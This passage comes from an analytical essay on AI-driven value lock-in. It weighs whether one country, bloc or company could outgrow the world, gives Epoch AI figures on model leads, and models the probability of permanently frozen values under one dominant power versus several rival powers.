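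He is more worried about copying. Imitating something is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up with richer countries in the twentieth century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

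One commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI systems have replaced human researchers, no humans will know the important secrets and foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition would be hard for a small nation to meet, since its rivals would have strong reasons to do both.

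A bloc that outgrew the rest might not stay together. If 51 of 100 equal parties left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only one was left. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and a single country would avoid this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

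A temporary lead could also become permanent. A country might produce 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it has invented everything useful, the others will catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before they do, it can keep its share after they have learned all it knows.

Davidson considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital, it would have $512 trillion after nine doublings. If its monopoly lasted only nine more months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate outgrowing the world would take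 more than eight years. He later added that faster doubling seems more plausible if AI has greatly improved itself first.

Even a country with 99% of world output would not necessarily be a central enforcer. If all countries spent the same share of output on arms, those producing the remaining 1% could stay independent wherever seizing territory cost more than 99 times as much as defending it.

### How close the leaders are now

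Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months. According to The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

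These figures make the race look closer than it is because they count models, not companies. The first five record-setters in Epoch AI's list of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of the four changes in the lead were between companies: Google overtook OpenAI, and OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later.

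Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how quickly the best capabilities spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far they are behind the best closed models:

| Published | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
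| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The last two estimates cover narrower skills, so the table doesn't show that the overall lag has doubled. But the lag may be longer than the overall estimates imply. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

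The gap between countries is wider than the gap between companies. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to around the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, but a difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into months, and even less into power. The open-weight model with the best cyber score in October 2026, GLM-5.3, is from the Chinese company Z.ai, so at least one Chinese company was then no more than about seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

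How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast technology is advancing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill considers a future in which AI packs a century of technological progress, or perhaps even 1,000 years of it, into a decade. Seven months would then equal about 6 years of progress at the ordinary speed in the first case and 58 in the second. Karnofsky suggests that being a few months ahead could amount to a lead of several centuries. For three months to equal 300 years, progress would have to be 1,200 times as fast as usual. MacAskill says that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, don't share many of his views on the subject.

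The recent figures are therefore good evidence against a company becoming dominant by staying ahead at today's pace. They are much weaker evidence about a race in which AI does most of the research, because nobody has yet seen how leads change in such a race. They also make an American-led bloc a likelier dominant power than any one company, since the lead keeps passing between American companies but hasn't left the country. A probability for a central enforcer below about 25% or above about 75% would be hard to defend.

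### Who would want to freeze their values

MacAskill thinks that once people can control the long-run future, some will probably try. His essay for Forethought gives examples of rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I banned the Mass a few years later. Stalin's purges killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938.

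These examples show that rulers often want to suppress other people's values, but hard freezing would also bind the rulers. Stalin killed people who might have limited his power, and a constitution that even he couldn't amend would have limited it too. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that there may be almost nobody willing to build an institution with a goal they could never change.

The best reason for rulers to bind themselves is fear of what comes later. MacAskill asks whether a liberal would want to risk a fascist takeover, or whether a fascist would want to risk a turn to communism or liberal democracy. A ruler who distrusts every possible successor might prefer a frozen constitution to any procedure a successor could use. Immortal rulers would not have the problem of successors, but they would have a selfish reason to preserve the system that keeps them in power.

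Other people might want to freeze only one principle. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of libertarians who set up permanent constraints against interfering with individual freedom. According to the paper, stability will probably matter most to people who want as much of the universe as possible to be used well and who care about the far future as much as the present, because almost all the resources they care about are still unclaimed.

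Karnofsky points out that elected governments today mostly try to improve people's lives, which requires change. Once there is little left to improve, they might come to prefer freezing things as they are.

Many people would rather leave room to reflect. MacAskill favours a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what to value before doing anything irreversible. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says that moral arguments have some influence on what people believe, though unfortunately a weak one, and that a long reflection would give them time to work. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asks whether this might be dangerous. If moral progress is a random walk and our present values are a lucky result, a thousand years of further change would probably make them worse. Anyone convinced by this would have a reason to freeze today's values. MacAskill replies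 that moral progress isn't generally a random walk.

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, also quotes his second-best option: if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". A society locked into exploring could still change its mind about almost everything else, so its values would be entrenched but not hard-frozen.

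### What the published estimates cover

Karnofsky divides long-run futures into three kinds. In one, governments lock in whatever they choose. In another, military competition continues and the most aggressive and productive beings end up with most of the galaxy. In the third, society stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people take deliberate measures to keep it that way. He supposes at one point that each has a one-third chance, but only to illustrate why this century might matter so much, and he says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

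MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. He is therefore estimating how much will be settled, and several very different histories could produce the same figure.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is 2,500. If there is a one-third chance that events this century will settle the matter completely, and otherwise the odds stay even, the expected variance falls by a third to about 1,667. An event that is certain to shift the odds to 79–21, in one direction or the other, would reduce the variance by about the same amount without freezing anything. MacAskill's examples include which country becomes the hegemon and how people divide up the stars,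 and both could matter greatly in a world whose values continue to change.

His figure does suggest a rough upper limit. If hard freezing settled everything about the future's value, and that value stayed as uncertain as it is now in worlds without freezing, the probability of hard freezing this century could be at most about a third. Extinction, AI takeover and path-dependence without freezing would account for part of that third. But hard freezing might happen later, and it might leave a lot unsettled, such as how well a frozen society carries out its values.

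### Five powers instead of one

If no central enforcer arises, the probability of hard freezing depends on how much of the world has to freeze. Suppose five equal powers each have a 30% chance of freezing their values, independently of one another, and that none can conquer the rest. Compare them with a single dominant power that also has a 30% chance:

| Share of resources under frozen values | One dominant power | Five equal powers |
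|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 16.8% |
| One-fifth | 0% | 36.0% |
| Two-fifths | 0% | 30.9% |
| Three-fifths | 0% | 13.2% |
| Four-fifths | 0% | 2.8% |
| All | 30% | 0.2% |

All five powers freeze in only 0.2% of cases, but at least one does in 83%. In both columns, an average of 30% of the world's resources end up under frozen values. Dividing power among more actors changes the spread of outcomes, but it changes the average only if it changes each actor's chance of freezing.

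So two people could agree about everything in this example and still disagree about whether multipolar worlds are safer. Someone who mainly fears that the whole future will be frozen should greatly prefer five powers, while someone who can't accept even one permanent tyranny should prefer a single power. Someone who only wants as many resources as possible to stay open to better ideas has no reason to prefer either.

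If a central enforcer has an even chance of arising, the probability that hard freezing covers everything is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.2%, or about 15%. The probability that at least one power is frozen is about 57%, and the expected frozen share is 30%. Because the first two figures differ by a factor of about four, readers could badly misinterpret an estimate of hard freezing that doesn't specify which measure it uses.

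As long as each power has the same chance of freezing, the average doesn't depend on whether the powers are equal or independent, but the spread does. If all five follow the same trends, they will freeze together or not at all, just as a single power would. If one of the five later conquers the others, and freezing neither helps nor hinders a conqueror, the chance that the winner has frozen values is again 30%. A frozen power would be more likely to win if it saved more than its rivals, and less likely if its values stopped it from using the best weapons.

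### Whether rivalry makes freezing more likely

Rivals may freeze less often than a dominant power would. Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the damage when one goes wrong. They may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, new technologies may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reformers. None of these works on a power that rules everyone. The Khmer Rouge, whose purges are among MacAskill's examples, had held power for less than four years when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and removed them.

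A world dictator would also have no critics to answer, and MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A world government run by an elected assembly would have these problems to a lesser degree.

However, rivalry can push states towards freezing. A government that fears foreign propaganda might make its officials and AI systems immune to all persuasion, including good arguments for reform. States might freeze some of their commitments so that rivals trust their treaties. And a ruler under threat can more easily present dissent as treason. All the purges MacAskill describes happened in a world of many competing states, so rivalry doesn't stop rulers from trying to entrench their beliefs.

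Rivalry probably reduces the overall chance of freezing as long as states can invade or overtake one another and people can travel between them. It would reduce that chance much less in a world with very strong defences. No army could free the people of a frozen state, and the state could forbid them to leave. Its neighbours could still set an example, but this would have no effect if the state had made its citizens unable to want what they saw. The protection Bostrom describes is therefore weakest in the multipolar worlds where hard freezing is most feasible.

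If rivalry among five powers reduced each one's chance of freezing from 30% to 20%, the expected frozen share would fall by the same amount. But there would still be a 67% chance that at least one of them would freeze. Each power's chance would have to be below about 7% for the five to be less likely than one dominant power, with its 30% chance, to produce any frozen territory.

### Chances that accumulate

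Some writers think arrangements open to revision will end up frozen if they last long enough. Karnofsky argues that a society that avoids lock-in keeps getting chances to choose it later, and that a society that favours lock-in may need only a few years to make it permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if societies have a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, they will eventually enter one.

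Even a small, constant chance of freezing each century makes freezing likely over a long enough period. If a society has a 0.1% chance of freezing its values each century, it has a 50% chance of freezing them within about 69,000 years. The chance that they are still not frozen after a million years is about 1 in 22,000.

Dividing power gives little protection over such periods. If five independent powers each have a 0.1% chance of freezing per century, the average wait is 20,000 years for the first to freeze and about 228,000 years for all five. Within a million years, all five will almost certainly have frozen. If the chance stays constant, P(*F* given no *D*) is therefore close to 1, and hard freezing needs only strong defences and time, not an enforcer.

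But the chance may fall over time. People might learn from experience how to keep their institutions open, or those most eager to freeze might do so early and leave behind a population that isn't interested. If the chance started at 0.1% and halved every century, a society would have a 99.8% chance of never freezing. If it halved only every 10,000 years, the chance of never freezing would still be about 87%.

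The argument also assumes that a frozen society never reopens. If open societies freeze at a rate of 0.1% per century and frozen ones reopen at the same rate, about half of all societies will be open in the long run. If frozen ones reopen only a hundredth as often, about 1% will be open. Going by estimates of what a dominant institution could achieve, reopening might be much rarer than that, so the possibility of reopening is a weaker objection than the possibility that the chance of freezing falls over time.

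A society might also make itself permanently resistant to freezing. Suppose that each century it has a 0.1% chance of freezing and a 0.4% chance of adopting a safeguard that works forever. Its chance of ever freezing is then 20%. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if all stable states ever become permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilisation has already taken place, since the society's resistance to freezing is itself fixed.

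### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox". Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him as saying that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His suggestions include protecting certain forms of free speech and adopting international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous. He thinks without such measures, the ideologies that produce the greatest military powers and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others.

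The paradox is less severe if the protective rules can be revised. Suppose that in one century out of every 1,000, a majority wants to freeze its values. An ordinary law against freezing would hardly delay that majority, because it could repeal the law. But if the constitution required majorities in two successive centuries, and the two votes were independent, the chance of freezing would be about 1 in a million per century. The society would then have a 99% chance of staying open for a million years.

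Such votes might not be independent, especially if the voters were immortal. A delay between votes prevents a freeze only if the majority changes its mind in the meantime. If half of the majorities that wanted to freeze lasted until the second vote, the chance of freezing would be 1 in 2,000 per century, and the society would almost certainly freeze within a million years.

The alternative is a safeguard that nobody can repeal. Germany's 1949 constitution has one, a clause that forbids any amendment abolishing certain basic principles, including democracy. An AI that enforced a clause like this forever would hard-freeze that one rule to keep the rest revisable. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the clause is worded, because later generations couldn't correct a mistake in it. For example, a ban on irrevocable changes to one's own mind might turn out to prohibit a medical treatment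 that everyone wanted.

Somebody would also have to apply the safeguard to every power. A power that is safe from conquest can freeze its own values whatever its neighbours think, so preventing this requires either its agreement in advance or someone able to overrule it. Keeping every power's values open to change may therefore need a central enforcer more than freezing them does.

Hanson's worry about central bodies applies to any such enforcer, because an authority strong enough to stop others from freezing their values could freeze everyone's. Suppose an authority stopped all five powers from freezing their values, but had a 0.05% chance per century of freezing its own and imposing them on everyone. That is half the risk each power posed, yet the chance of the whole world's values being frozen within a million years would still be more than 99%. To keep that chance below 10%, the authority's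 average risk would have to be less than about 1 in 95,000 per century.
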